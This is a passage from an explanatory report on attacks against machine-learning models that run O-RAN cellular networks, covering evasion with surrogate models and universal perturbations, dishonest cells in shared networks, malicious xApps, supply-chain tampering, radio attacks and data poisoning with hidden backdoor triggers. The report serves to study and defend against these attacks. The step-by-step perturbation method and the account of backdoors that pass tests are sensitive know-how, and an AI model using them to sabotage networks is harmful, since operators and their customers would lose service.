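The incentive to attack is less clear than the feasibility. A myopic attack costs little, and a phone that sends strange measurements could simply be faulty, so *C* and *q* are both small. But Apruzzese and colleagues define the attacker's goal as damage to the operator, and the attacker doesn't receive the penalties that the operator pays its customers. A rival, a saboteur or an extortionist does gain from the damage, while an ordinary subscriber gains something like the 3% in the power-allocation test.

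### Nearby radios

An attacker with a radio transmitter close to a cell can listen to whatever the network sends unencrypted and add interference that changes what base stations and other people's phones measure, and therefore what the models receive. Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, note that the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security working group accepts that an attacker can design such interference without knowing the model. Certificates and access rights don't prevent this, because the interference distorts the measurement before the base station records it. Katsis and colleagues suggest cross-checking the measurements from several radio units, since a single transmitter is unlikely to disturb them all consistently.

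A radio attacker can also use data from inside the network. The near-real-time controller can pass live analyses of the network to approved outside customers over an interface called Y1. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which such a customer forwarded the data to a jammer, a transmitter that drowns out other signals. The jammer could then stay silent when there was little traffic to disrupt. It did about as much harm as a jammer that transmits all the time, with much less energy. The customer held valid credentials, so stronger authentication would not have stopped the attack.

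### Dishonest cells in a shared network

Operators increasingly share radio equipment. Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica Deutschland give each other access to thousands of sites, and in the United Kingdom four operators use the same small indoor cells from Freshwave. O-RAN makes sharing easier, because one company's controller can manage cells that another company runs. The controller has few independent ways to check the figures those cells report.

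In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) considered an operator that earns money according to the number of phones its cells serve. They connected a network simulator to the O-RAN Software Community's controller, which moves phones much as in the train passenger example. The attacking cell first trained a *surrogate model*, an imitation of the prediction model, and used it to find false reports that would produce a high forecast. On average, the cell ended up with 248.5% more phones than it would have had with honest reports, or roughly three and a half times as many.

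The team also built a detector that learns what each cell's reports normally look like in the context of the whole network, and flags reports that don't fit. It classified reports with 99.2% accuracy in tests on simulated attacks, but this doesn't show how well it would work against a partner that knows about the detector and inflates its figures slowly.

This attacker does not need to break in and can easily pass off false reports as a calibration error. But the attack pays only where the contract ties income to the number of phones, and a partner that gets caught risks losing the contract. Besides dishonesty, Katsis and colleagues list two other risks in sharing: configuration mistakes that give one operator excessive rights over a shared radio unit, and weak encryption that lets one operator read another's traffic.

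### Links between base station and controller

An attacker can also alter genuine reports as they travel over the E2 interface to the controller. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (Groen, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) warns that without proper encryption and authentication, an intruder on this link could insert false measurements or commands.

The O-RAN specifications call for encrypting E2 with IPsec, which also detects altered messages. Operators have worried that encryption would slow the link, so Groen and colleagues measured its effect. It added at least 57 bytes to each packet and at most 50 microseconds of processing time, or 0.5% of the fastest near-real-time control loop (10 milliseconds). The slowest encryption algorithm carried 505 megabits per second and the fastest 1,370, while the E2 traffic for ten phones averaged 3.5. Speed is therefore a poor reason to leave the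 link unencrypted, at least for small cells. If E2 traffic grew in proportion to the number of phones, 1,000 phones would generate 350 megabits per second, and the operator would have to choose its algorithm and processors with some care.

Encryption protects the reports only in transit. According to *KPI Poisoning* (2025), an attacker who takes over the base-station unit that sends the reports can produce the same false ones, properly encrypted and authenticated. The paper rates the possible harm as high for traffic steering and moderate for quality guarantees on network slices. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026), which maps published attacks and defences to the parts of the architecture, finds that most proposed defences protect the controllers, while the lower layers of the base station remain much less studied.

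### Malicious apps and the checks on them

An app on one of the controllers has far more reach than a phone or a single cell. Katsis and colleagues checked what the O-RAN specifications let apps do. An xApp can read each phone's signal quality, throughput and delay, and follow the phone from cell to cell. With the right permissions, it can also order a particular phone's handover to another cell or change how much capacity a slice gets. An rApp can set policies for many cells at once and change their configuration.

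Three controls stand between a malicious app and these powers. Gajjar and colleagues describe them in detail:

- *Signed packages.* The app arrives with a cryptographic signature, and the operator's platform checks that nobody has altered the package since the supplier signed it.
- *Certificates.* Each app holds a digital identity document with a trusted authority's signature. The app and the platform verify each other's certificates before they exchange data.
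- *Role-based access.* The operator gives each app a role, and the role determines which data the app may read or write. Additional rules can take account of the app's function or the circumstances.

These controls are industry requirements as well as researchers' suggestions. ETSI, the European standards body, published the O-RAN ALLIANCE's requirements as *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025). O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) calls the publication of its four main security documents by ETSI and a North American counterpart a major milestone. Each control still has a known gap.

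A signature identifies the supplier and shows that the package is intact, but not that the software is harmless. Katsis and colleagues cite the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders inserted malicious code before the software maker built and signed its product, so the malicious version carried a valid signature. Harmful code can also stay inactive during the checks, according to a US government review quoted by Gajjar and colleagues.

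Roles are hard to define correctly. The specifications define hundreds of parameters, and 22 of them concern the service quality of a single type of data connection. An operator in a hurry may grant an app write access when it only needs to read, and the app can then change figures that other apps rely on. Apps and specifications change often, so a role that was right one year can grant too much access the next. Katsis and colleagues propose granting permissions by task, such as collecting performance figures for one cell, and giving each task only the rights it needs.

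The largest gap comes after admission. Gajjar and colleagues found that most controllers don't monitor what an app does once it is running. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) proposes checking the integrity of apps while they run, which would detect software altered since its approval. An app that was already malicious when the operator approved it would presumably still pass.

The software has also fallen short of the specifications. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) reports that a penetration test of μONOS, an open-source controller, found authentication flaws and weak access control. *Open RAN*, from the security company Trend Micro, reports that an xApp could crash part of a controller. Commercial products may be better, but vendors publish too little about them for outsiders to tell.

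A malicious app with control rights may not need to attack a model, because an xApp that can order handovers can move the phones itself. Misleading another app's model is useful mainly to an app that can write data but not issue commands, or to an attacker who wants the other app to be blamed. Gajjar and colleagues give the example of a state-linked rApp that offers to prepare performance figures for other apps and distorts them so that a power-saving app shuts down cells. Their experiments, on a testbed and an emulator, show that an app with access only to data can mislead models in this way.

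### The supply chain

An attacker who can't get an app approved can tamper with one that the operator already trusts. *Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) describes how this can happen at several stages of an app's life. The attacker can corrupt a software component while the supplier is building the app, steal the supplier's signing key, replace the package in the online store, or send out a tampered update. A successful attacker gains the app's access and may reach every operator that uses it.

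Attackers already use such methods against AI software. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe how in late 2022 someone published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Installation tools gave the false package priority over the real one, and it collected users' files and passed them on. In early 2024, investigators found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face that could run harmful code on the computers that loaded them. None of these incidents was aimed at cellular networks, but a supplier of xApps may well use the same tools.

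Chiu proposes that operators grade each app from 0 to 3 on three kinds of evidence: how the supplier develops software, a full list of the app's components, and proof of where and how the supplier built the app. The app's overall grade is the lowest of the three, and the operator admits only apps that reach the grade it requires. In a worked scenario, a tampered update fails at level 2 because its build record doesn't match the expected one. Chiu has not measured how often such a scheme would wrongly accept or reject an app.

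Models are harder to inspect than ordinary software because an expert can read a program's code but learns little from reading a model's weights. Katsis and colleagues therefore suggest that suppliers also provide test data and a description of the training data, so that the operator can test the model before using it.

### Easier routes and missing evidence

The known breaches count against the incentive argument, because attackers got what they wanted without attacking a model. Gajjar and colleagues mention a breach at the Japanese company NTT Com that exposed information on nearly 18,000 organisations, possibly through stolen credentials, weak login checks or unpatched systems, and a badly configured system at the British operator Virgin Media O2 that exposed the locations of devices. They offer these cases as signs that an attacker could plant a malicious app, but the cases are at least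 as good evidence that an attacker with such access often doesn't need one.

Jamming is another alternative to subtle manipulation. Aizikovich and colleagues summarise earlier work on a traffic-steering model in which calculated changes to the phones' measurements reduced coverage by up to 50% and jamming by up to 25%. A saboteur who wants to disrupt service in one district for an hour may accept the smaller effect because jamming requires no knowledge of the model. However, a jammer has to keep transmitting, which makes it easier to find, and it can't favour one phone or one company's cells.

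Many of the models are also not deployed yet. The most advanced operators mainly run rApps, so an attack on a traffic-steering xApp has few live targets for now.

The research literature can give a misleading picture of real attacks. Many published attacks calculate a model's *gradients*, which show how to change each input to shift the answer the most. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and other researchers, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who had done this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still repeats the finding for attacks on models that detect network intrusions, and describes simple blind changes as more practical. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023),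 academics without malicious intent carried out many of the "real-world" attacks on AI in published research, and ordinary security measures would often have stopped them.

The evidence is similar for the models that control cellular networks. Apruzzese and colleagues worked with public data, Aizikovich and colleagues with a simulator, and Gajjar and colleagues with a testbed and an emulator. None of them reports a confirmed attack on an operator's live model. That is weak evidence of safety, because a phone in the wrong cell looks like an ordinary fault and most controllers don't monitor their apps' behaviour. Salt Typhoon went unnoticed for about five years using far cruder methods. But the lack of reported attacks is equally compatible with nobody having tried.

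Fraud detection is the exception, as the trade in SIM boxes that imitate people shows. All four premises hold here, at least for fraudsters who can afford the long-run expense that Kouam and colleagues describe: they have money at stake, the classifier can block them, they control the behaviour it classifies, and they don't need gradients to fool it.

Smith and Ingram's view weakens the contrast between ordinary hacking and attacks on AI. They think conventional cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker already has access. An intruder with a stolen password can alter a model's data or replace its files instead of tricking it from outside. Models are therefore still at risk where poor passwords make elaborate attacks unnecessary.

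Better ordinary security can also make the AI the more attractive target. If the operator in the invented example protects its administrator accounts well enough that the password route works only 20% of the time instead of 50%, the state's expected gain from that route drops from 28 to −2, while its expected gain from misleading the power-saving model stays at 10.

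## Evasion: feeding a model misleading inputs

A cell that inflates its reports to attract phones and a SIM box that imitates human customers are both carrying out evasion attacks. They alter the model's inputs without changing the model itself.

### What counts as evasion

Let *x* be the list of numbers a model receives, *f*(*x*) its answer and *d* the *perturbation*, the change the attacker adds. The attacker has one of two goals:

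- *Untargeted*: any wrong answer will do, so the attacker looks for a *d* with *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *f*(*x*).
- *Targeted*: the attacker wants a particular answer *t*, and looks for a *d* with *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*.

In both cases *d* must stay small, which researchers write as ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε. Here ‖*d*‖ is the size of *d*, and ε (epsilon) is the attacker's budget, the largest size allowed. Two common measures of size are the largest change to any single number in the list and the straight-line distance between *x* and *x* + *d*.

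The methods come mostly from image recognition, where the limit on *d* ensures that a person would still see the same picture. In a cellular network, an attacker keeps *d* small because a small change to stored data is less likely to trip a check, and a weak radio signal uses less power and is harder to detect. If nobody is checking, the attacker does not need to keep *d* small.

*Jamming* drowns a signal in noise or interference until the receiver can't decode it, whether or not a model is involved. *Spoofing* fakes an identity, as a fake base station does. In evasion, by contrast, the sender may be genuine and every message may arrive intact, but the model still gives a wrong answer. The categories can overlap, because an attacker can use evasion to spoof a device. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) describes attacks on a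 model that recognises individual LoRa transmitters by the quirks of their signals (LoRa is a low-power radio standard for sensors). Small changes to recorded signals made the model attribute up to 98.9% of packets to a device of the attacker's choice.

### A small step across the boundary

Suppose a model decides whether a jammer is active from two numbers between 0 and 1: the share of data blocks lost, *a*, and the signal quality, *b*. It computes a score

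*s* = 4*a* − 3*b* − 0.1

and reports interference when *s* is above 0. The decision boundary is the line where *s* equals 0. For *a* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.60 the score is 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the model reports interference.

Suppose an attacker can change each number by at most 0.02. Lost blocks raise the score and good signal quality lowers it, so the attacker reduces *a* to 0.48 and increases *b* to 0.62. The score becomes 1.92 − 1.86 − 0.1 = −0.04, and the model reports a clear channel. Changes of the same size in other directions fail because the score stays above zero. It is 0.12 if both numbers go up, 0.08 if both go down, and 0.24 if *a* goes up and *b* goes down.

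Random noise would therefore succeed only if it happened to push both numbers the right way, which gets less likely as the list gets longer. In a simple model of this kind with *n* inputs and equally large weights, well-chosen changes add up while random ones mostly cancel, so the well-chosen changes move the score about √*n* times as far. A small colour picture of 128 × 128 points, with three values per point, has 49,152 inputs, which makes the advantage about 220-fold. Neural networks are not this simple, but many of them behave roughly this way close to any one input.

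In a neural network the attacker can't read the right direction off two weights and has to calculate the gradient. The *fast gradient sign method* then does what the toy attacker did. If *J* measures how wrong the model's answer is, the altered input is

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇*J*),

so each number moves by ε in whichever direction makes the answer worse. *Projected gradient descent* repeats this in smaller steps and pulls the total change back within the budget after each one. Other methods, such as DeepFool, look for the smallest change that flips the answer. In the toy example that is the straight-line distance to the boundary, 0.1 / √(4² + 3²) = 0.02.

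All of these need the model's weights, and early studies of attacks on O-RAN apps assumed that the attacker had them. Aizikovich and colleagues summarise a 2023 testbed study by Sapavath and colleagues in which both gradient methods misled an xApp that detects interference, and a 2024 study in which the same methods misled a model that manages phones' connections. These white-box studies showed that the models are fragile, but gave little evidence of who could exploit this, since suppliers have good reason to keep their weights private.

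### Copying a model from its answers

Gajjar and colleagues removed that assumption. Their attacker runs a malicious app that can read another app's inputs, observe its outputs and write to the shared data. The outputs are labels without confidence scores.

Their main target is an xApp that looks for jammers in the signal from phone to base station. One version reads a *spectrogram*, a picture of signal strength across frequency and time, and another reads four performance figures. When the xApp finds interference, the base station adapts how densely it packs data and how much error protection it adds; otherwise it uses a fixed setting. The team built a 4G/5G testbed with software radios, the O-RAN Software Community's controller and a real jammer, and recorded 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with interference.

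The attacker collects pairs of inputs and the target model's answers, then trains several standard image-recognition networks to reproduce those answers, stopping each one when it no longer improves on pairs held back for checking. The network that agrees best with the target becomes the surrogate. The attacker here copies the target only to mislead it, while some attackers want the copy itself.

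DenseNet, a large network trained to copy the xApp, agreed with it on 99.6% of the spectrograms. ResNet, also large, agreed on 98.8%, the lightweight MobileNet on 82.8%, and a single-layer network on only 62.3%. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradients to find input changes that fool it, hoping they will also fool the xApp.

### One change for many inputs

Calculating a separate change for each input takes too long for the near-real-time controller, which has to act within a second. Even the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient calculation, took 1.4 seconds per spectrogram on MobileNet and 4 seconds on DenseNet. Gajjar and colleagues report that 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms, respectively, would have passed unaltered during the calculation, which fits a new spectrogram arriving every half second. Methods that repeat the gradient calculation were even slower.

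Their solution is a *universal perturbation*, a single change *u* that flips the answer for most inputs. The attacker calculates it in advance:

1. Start with *u* = 0 and a set of observed inputs.
2. Add *u* to an input. If the surrogate's answer has not changed, find the smallest extra change that flips it and add that to *u*.
3. If *u* has grown beyond the budget ε, shrink it back.
4. Go through the inputs repeatedly until *u* flips the desired share of them.

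During the attack, the malicious app only has to add *u* to each spectrogram, which takes almost no time. A targeted version replaces "flips the answer" in step 2 with "produces the answer *t*".

### How large the change has to be

The next table shows the interference xApp's accuracy, in percent, after changes of different sizes to its input pictures. ε limits the change to each value in a picture. The published figures suggest that these values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 would be a tenth of the full range. The first two rows use a surrogate with the same design as the xApp, which a real attacker would have only by luck.

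| Surrogate and type of change | ε = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, tailored | 54.8 | 22.0 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Same design, universal | 94.8 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 60.3 | 35.8 |
| DenseNet, tailored | 91.8 | 87.2 | 66.2 | 39.8 | 22.1 |
| DenseNet, universal | 99.4 | 98.8 | 89.2 | 74.5 | 37.3 |
| MobileNet, tailored | 96.5 | 89.9 | 63.6 | 48.9 | 38.2 |
| MobileNet, universal | 99.3 | 96.9 | 92.7 | 84.7 | 59.8 |

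The practical attack, which uses a universal change from a copied model, hardly works when the change is small. With a DenseNet copy and ε = 0.1, the xApp was still right 98.8% of the time. Half the spectrograms contained interference, so guessing would score 50%. The DenseNet change pushed the xApp's accuracy below 50% only at ε = 0.5, and the MobileNet change never did.

Comparing attacks at the same ε is slightly unfair to universal changes, because they use less of the change that ε allows. At ε = 0.5, DenseNet's universal change altered the values by 0.159 on average, against 0.413 for the tailored one. When the average size was roughly equal, attacks built on the four copied models worked slightly better with universal changes than with tailored ones. Gajjar and colleagues also call their attack comparable to an earlier white-box attack, which needed an ε 0.09 smaller. That gap is modest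 if the attacker can make large changes, but serious if ε must stay near 0.1.

A surrogate that agrees more often with the original model does not necessarily produce a stronger attack. ResNet matched 98.8% of the xApp's answers, and its universal change at ε = 0.5 reduced the xApp's accuracy to 76.4%. The single-layer network matched only 62.3%, yet its change reduced accuracy slightly further, to 72.0%. Two models can agree on ordinary inputs and still have different decision boundaries elsewhere, and the attack depends on those boundaries.

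The live test used MobileNet because DenseNet was too slow for the tailored attack, which was included as a comparison. The universal change made the xApp miss the jammer, so the base station stayed on its fixed setting, errors rose and throughput fell. The tailored attack did less harm because the xApp kept getting correct data while the attacker was still calculating each change.

### Switching off cells

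The other target is a power-saving rApp. Its model takes as input how much of their capacity a group of cells has been using, and chooses among six actions: switch on either or both of two extra cells, or switch off either or both. Switching off both cells at a busy hour does the most damage, so the team used targeted universal changes to push the model toward a specific wrong action. They trained and tested the model on 40 days of data from a city's network.

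In this table, the first number is the percentage of attempts that produced the attacker's chosen answer, and the second is the percentage that produced any wrong answer.

| Surrogate | ε = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 8.8 / 15.4 | 18.7 / 33.1 | 41.2 / 66.4 | 52.4 / 79.2 | 78.6 / 95.3 |
| MobileNet | 1.2 / 7.5 | 14.6 / 25.2 | 11.4 / 34.6 | 20.9 / 49.8 | 68.8 / 90.0 |
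| ResNet | 3.3 / 6.1 | 1.4 / 16.1 | 37.6 / 58.5 | 30.2 / 59.1 | 59.1 / 89.6 |
| DenseNet | 6.0 / 12.2 | 1.7 / 16.6 | 0.0 / 23.2 | 44.6 / 69.7 | 32.4 / 63.8 |

A larger change to the input does not reliably make the attack more successful. DenseNet's success rate fell to zero at ε = 0.2, then rose and fell again as ε increased. Gajjar and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered values have to stay within the valid range, which cuts off part of the change. DenseNet was the best surrogate against the xApp but among the worst against the rApp, although it had copied 99.4% of the rApp's answers. An attacker can't easily tell in advance which surrogate will work, and every trial on the live network risks detection.

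Time matters less for an rApp. Projected gradient descent with DenseNet produced the attacker's chosen output more often than any universal perturbation. But it took almost 30 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. That delay becomes a problem when one app manages thousands of cells.

The team tested the attack's effect on service in an emulator with three large coverage cells and six smaller capacity cells that overlap them. The attack made the rApp switch off two of the six capacity cells at peak time. Phones on those two cells moved to the coverage cell, which was already serving other phones, and download throughput dropped abruptly. The paper plots the drop but gives no percentage. The experiment shows that a wrong output from the model can affect customers' service, though the size of the loss would depend on how busy the remaining cell was.

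### Adversarial training and distillation

*Adversarial training* adds altered inputs with their correct answers to the training data, so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. For the interference xApp, Gajjar and colleagues altered each of 1,500 training examples by seven different amounts, then trained on the 10,500 results plus the originals. *Defensive distillation* trains a new model on the probabilities an existing model assigns to each answer. This smooths the decision boundary and is supposed to make the gradients too small for an attacker to use. Neither defence slows the model once it is running.

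Distillation barely helped, raising the average change the attacker needed by only 0.05. Gajjar and colleagues think this is because the attacker uses the gradients of a surrogate trained on the defended model's answers, rather than the defended model's own gradients. Adversarial training raised the average change needed by 0.16, to about 0.35, which implies about 0.19 for the undefended model. Results for the power-saving rApp were mostly similar, except that distillation was the better defence against small changes.

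An average change of 0.35 is a third of the whole range, and a simple check on the stored data might well detect it. Gajjar and colleagues recommend such checks but leave them to future work. Their test may also overstate how well adversarial training works, because they made the altered training examples with the same DenseNet surrogate that the attacker used. An operator would not know which surrogate an attacker would use. Kirana and colleagues warn that a model can become so specialised in the alterations it was trained on that it resists new ones less well, and that the extra computing adversarial training requires may be too much for parts of the radio network.

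### The dishonest cell

To mislead the model, a cell in a shared network only has to misreport its own data, which routinely goes into the controller's store, whereas the malicious app has to alter another party's data.

Aizikovich and colleagues take the attacker's motive from economic studies of network sharing. A customer pays her home operator, which pays another operator to serve her when it lacks the capacity to do so itself. A cell that attracts phones under false pretences therefore takes income from neighbouring cells. Someone who had compromised a cell's supply chain could also use the attack to damage service rather than earn money.

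To build its surrogate of the speed predictor, the dishonest cell needs to know which steering method the network uses. It sorts the forecasts into four grades, from poor to excellent, and uses HopSkipJump, a search method that needs only a model's outputs and no gradients, to find altered reports that raise its grade.

In the simulation, 50 phones moved around among six cells. The cell served 4.27 phones on average with honest reports and 10.61 with false ones, a gain of 148.5%. Aizikovich and colleagues give the gain as 248.5%, but that figure is 10.61 as a percentage of 4.27. The busiest neighbour's average fell from 14.34 phones to 8.21. When two cells sent false reports at once, one gained 54% and the other 146%, and the same neighbour lost half its phones.

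Each scenario has only one honest run for comparison, and the two runs differ a lot. One honest cell served an average of 14.0 phones in the first and 6.8 in the second. But the main cheat's gain was nearly the same in both scenarios, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The team's detector relies on *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained only on honest reports reconstructs them well and false ones badly, so the detector flags reports with a large reconstruction error. Each cell has two autoencoders. The first learns to compress 11 figures about the cell, such as its throughput and the number of phones arriving and leaving. The second tries to reconstruct those figures from the compressed record and the average of the other cells' records. Accuracy was 91.7% with the first autoencoder alone and 99.2% with both.

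The detector caught every false report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 18% of the reports were false, and that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of the honest ones. Real networks would presumably contain far fewer false reports. If one report in a thousand were false, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms for every correct one. Aizikovich and colleagues found that judging several consecutive reports together removed the false alarms in their tests but missed some attacks. An operator could accept those misses, because a cell has to keep sending false reports to keep earning extra income.

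### Attacks on learned radio functions

Models inside the radio link take the signal itself as input, so an attacker could in principle attack them with a transmitter and no access to the network's data. Two studies from October 2026 examine such attacks on functions that operators are starting to try out.

*Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack on the paired neural networks that compress to 208 bits, and then reconstruct, a phone's report on how the air distorts the signal. The phone works out the distortion from *pilots*, known test signals that the base station sends. The simulated attacker transmits during the pilots, so the phone measures the wrong distortion. The phone then reports that measurement without error, so the error checks on the report find nothing wrong.

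The attacker in the main test used 40% of the pilots' energy and had a direct path to the phone ten times stronger than all reflections together. Zhai and colleagues measured the error in the base station's reconstruction as a share of the true channel's energy:

| Attack | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Random noise | 9% |
| Crafted signal | 121% |

An error above 100% is worse than reconstructing nothing. The crafted signal cut the link's maximum data rate by about 26%, while noise of the same energy had almost no effect.

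Much of this depends on the attacker's position and knowledge. The crafted signal worked even when the attacker knew only the typical properties of its path to the phone, as long as part of the signal travelled directly. When the signal arrived only by reflection, the error was only 14%. It rose to 134% if the attacker knew the exact path at that moment, which would be hard to find out in practice. The attacker also knew both neural networks and the pilots in full, and had 32 antennas whose signals reached the phone about as strongly as the base station's.

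Zhai and colleagues retrained the two networks against an attack generator that kept adapting to them. The old attack then caused an error of 44%, but a new attack designed for the retrained networks caused 59%, so testing with the old attack alone would have overstated how well the defence worked. Even under the new attack, the error was half what it had been before retraining, but the data rate recovered only slightly. In a related test, the training raised the error in normal operation from 6% to 9%.

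In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) studied *neural receivers*, which replace several of the steps a base station uses to recover data from a phone's signal. A conventional error-correcting decoder then corrects the neural network's errors. Standard gradient attacks on this combination did no better than noise, which made the receivers look robust.

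As with distillation, faint gradients had hidden the weakness. The decoder works in ten rounds, and the gradient shrank more than ten-thousandfold on its way back through them, so the attack had almost no gradient to work with. Saini and colleagues changed the attack to maximise errors before the decoder. On one of the two receivers they tested, the new attack destroyed half of all data blocks with a tenth of the signal's power, while noise needed about 70%. Its changes to the signal also worked on radio channels for which the team had not designed them.

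The most portable changes were concentrated in the parts of the signal that carry pilots. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' results and makes sense, because the receiver uses pilots to measure the channel, and everything it does later depends on that measurement. But the team added the changes directly at the receiver's antennas, and they say this shows a weakness in the receiver model, not a practical over-the-air attack.

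### What a real transmitter could do

An attacker's signal changes as it travels through the air. Radio waves at 3.5 GHz, a common 5G frequency, are about 8.6 centimetres long. If the attacker's path to the receiver changes by half that length relative to the genuine signal's path, the added signal arrives with its sign reversed. In the toy classifier, this would raise *a* and lower *b*, making the model more certain of the correct answer. If the transmitter were in a moving car, the sign would reverse every few centimetres.

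Choosing how strong to make the perturbation is also difficult. *DeepGuard* (2025) notes that attacks on learned transmission systems exist mainly as numerical simulations, and that a real attacker doesn't know how strong the genuine signal is at the receiver. A cautious attacker would therefore have to transmit more power than necessary, and lose some of the advantage over plain jamming.

*SATversary* (2025) studied models that recognise satellites by their signals and found that the most disruptive attack signals were largely the same for every message and transmitter. An attacker can therefore prepare one universal signal in advance and send it at the right moment, which is much easier than analysing and reacting to each message. Pilots suit this approach because they come at known times.

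An attacker can also respond to the channel in real time, at least on Wi-Fi. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an attack on systems that infer what people are doing from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. Software radios measured the channel, calculated a change and transmitted it, and the results over the air followed roughly the same pattern as the offline ones. At the two power levels for which the paper gives figures, 99.7% and 96.3% of the data packets still arrived, so the Wi-Fi link remained usable. The calculation took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between measurements. A cellular scheduler often works in steps of a millisecond or less, so an attacker there would have far less time to spare.

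The most practical radio attack on a learned cellular function is probably a prepared signal aimed at the pilots, sent from a spot with a clear view of the target. The attacker still needs a good copy of the model. The app in Gajjar and colleagues' experiments could build one because it had access to the xApp's outputs, but a transmitter outside the network has access to neither a phone's channel estimate nor a base station's decoded bits. Phones that misreport their own measurements and cells that inflate their own figures avoid the physical problems of a radio attack because they send the false values as ordinary data.

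An attacker can also mislead a model with crude interference instead of a crafted signal. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, simulated a cell whose learned controller shares 11 blocks of spectrum among three slices, which need 5, 3 and 1 blocks. The attacker couldn't touch the controller's inputs and could jam only 5 blocks at a time. It learned to leave the largest slice alone and jam the two smaller ones, which then missed their service guarantees far more often. The failed transmissions also lowered the score the controller learns from, and the controller took a while to recover after the jamming stopped. Because the interference changes what the controller learns, this attack is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

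## Poisoning: corrupting what a model learns

A poisoning attack alters the training data or the model itself, so the model keeps making wrong decisions even when its inputs are accurate. An evasion attack, by contrast, ends when the attacker stops altering the inputs.

Research on cellular networks uses the word "poisoning" more loosely. *KPI poisoning*, named after the key performance indicators that base stations report, often means sending false figures to a model that is already running, which is evasion. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* proposes a detector for such attacks. It learns how the figures normally change over time and flags reports that break the pattern before an xApp acts on them. The same false report can also poison a later model if the operator stores it and uses it for training.

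### Data, model files and shared training

An attacker can tamper at three points:

- *Training data.* The attacker adds false records, alters genuine ones or changes their labels, which are the right answers attached to them. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the attacker changes the scores instead.
- *The model file.* The attacker edits the weights of a finished model or trains it further on other data. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, note that researchers have studied this form less. Vyas, Caron and colleagues, in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, look at backdoors in reinforcement-learning models that an attacker can add after training, and one of their methods changes the weights directly without any data.
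- *Updates in federated learning.* A participant sends the server harmful changes to the shared model. *FLAegis* (2025) distinguishes dishonest participants who corrupt their own data, for instance by swapping labels, from those who skip the training and invent a harmful update.

The attacker also has a choice of goals. *General degradation* makes the model worse at its whole job, which an operator has a fair chance of noticing in tests before installing it. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Ordinary test data does not contain the trigger, so the model passes the tests. A backdoor takes more work, because somebody has to get the trigger into the live inputs later.

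### How mislabelled records move a decision boundary

Suppose a model detects jamming from one number, the share of data blocks lost. It learns the average loss of the training records labelled "clear" and the average of those labelled "interference", and sets its decision boundary halfway between the two. With ten clear records averaging 0.20 and ten interference records averaging 0.60, the boundary is 0.40.

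The attacker now adds records with a loss of 0.80 and the label "clear":

| False records added | Average of "clear" records | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

A jammer that destroys 48% of the blocks would trigger an alarm from the clean model, but not from the one trained with five false records. To get the same result by evasion, the attacker would have to falsify every report during the jamming to bring the figure below 0.40. The poisoned model misses the jammer even when the reports are truthful, in every cell where the model is used. Restarting the software doesn't fix the model, and retraining on the same archive produces the same boundary. The operator has to find the false records or go back to a version trained before they arrived. Losada and colleagues note that a poisoned model may stay in service for a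 long time without raising suspicion, and may distort the planning of managers who rely on its output.

A backdoor needs a model that can learn exceptions. Suppose the five false records share an unusual detail, such as exactly 19 connected phones. A neural network can then learn that high loss means interference except when there are 19 phones. The boundary for all other inputs can stay near 0.40, so tests on ordinary data would not reveal the backdoor.

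### How false records get into a network's training data

Operators mostly train models in the central management system. According to Mayhoub and colleagues, the measurements originate in phones, radio units, and the distributed and central units, so anyone who can falsify a measurement at the edge may influence a centrally trained model.

Groen and colleagues give the example of a phone that reports low throughput while getting high throughput. An xApp or rApp trained on such data would make worse decisions. The base station can count throughput itself, so reports of signal strength, which only the phone can measure, are probably easier to falsify.

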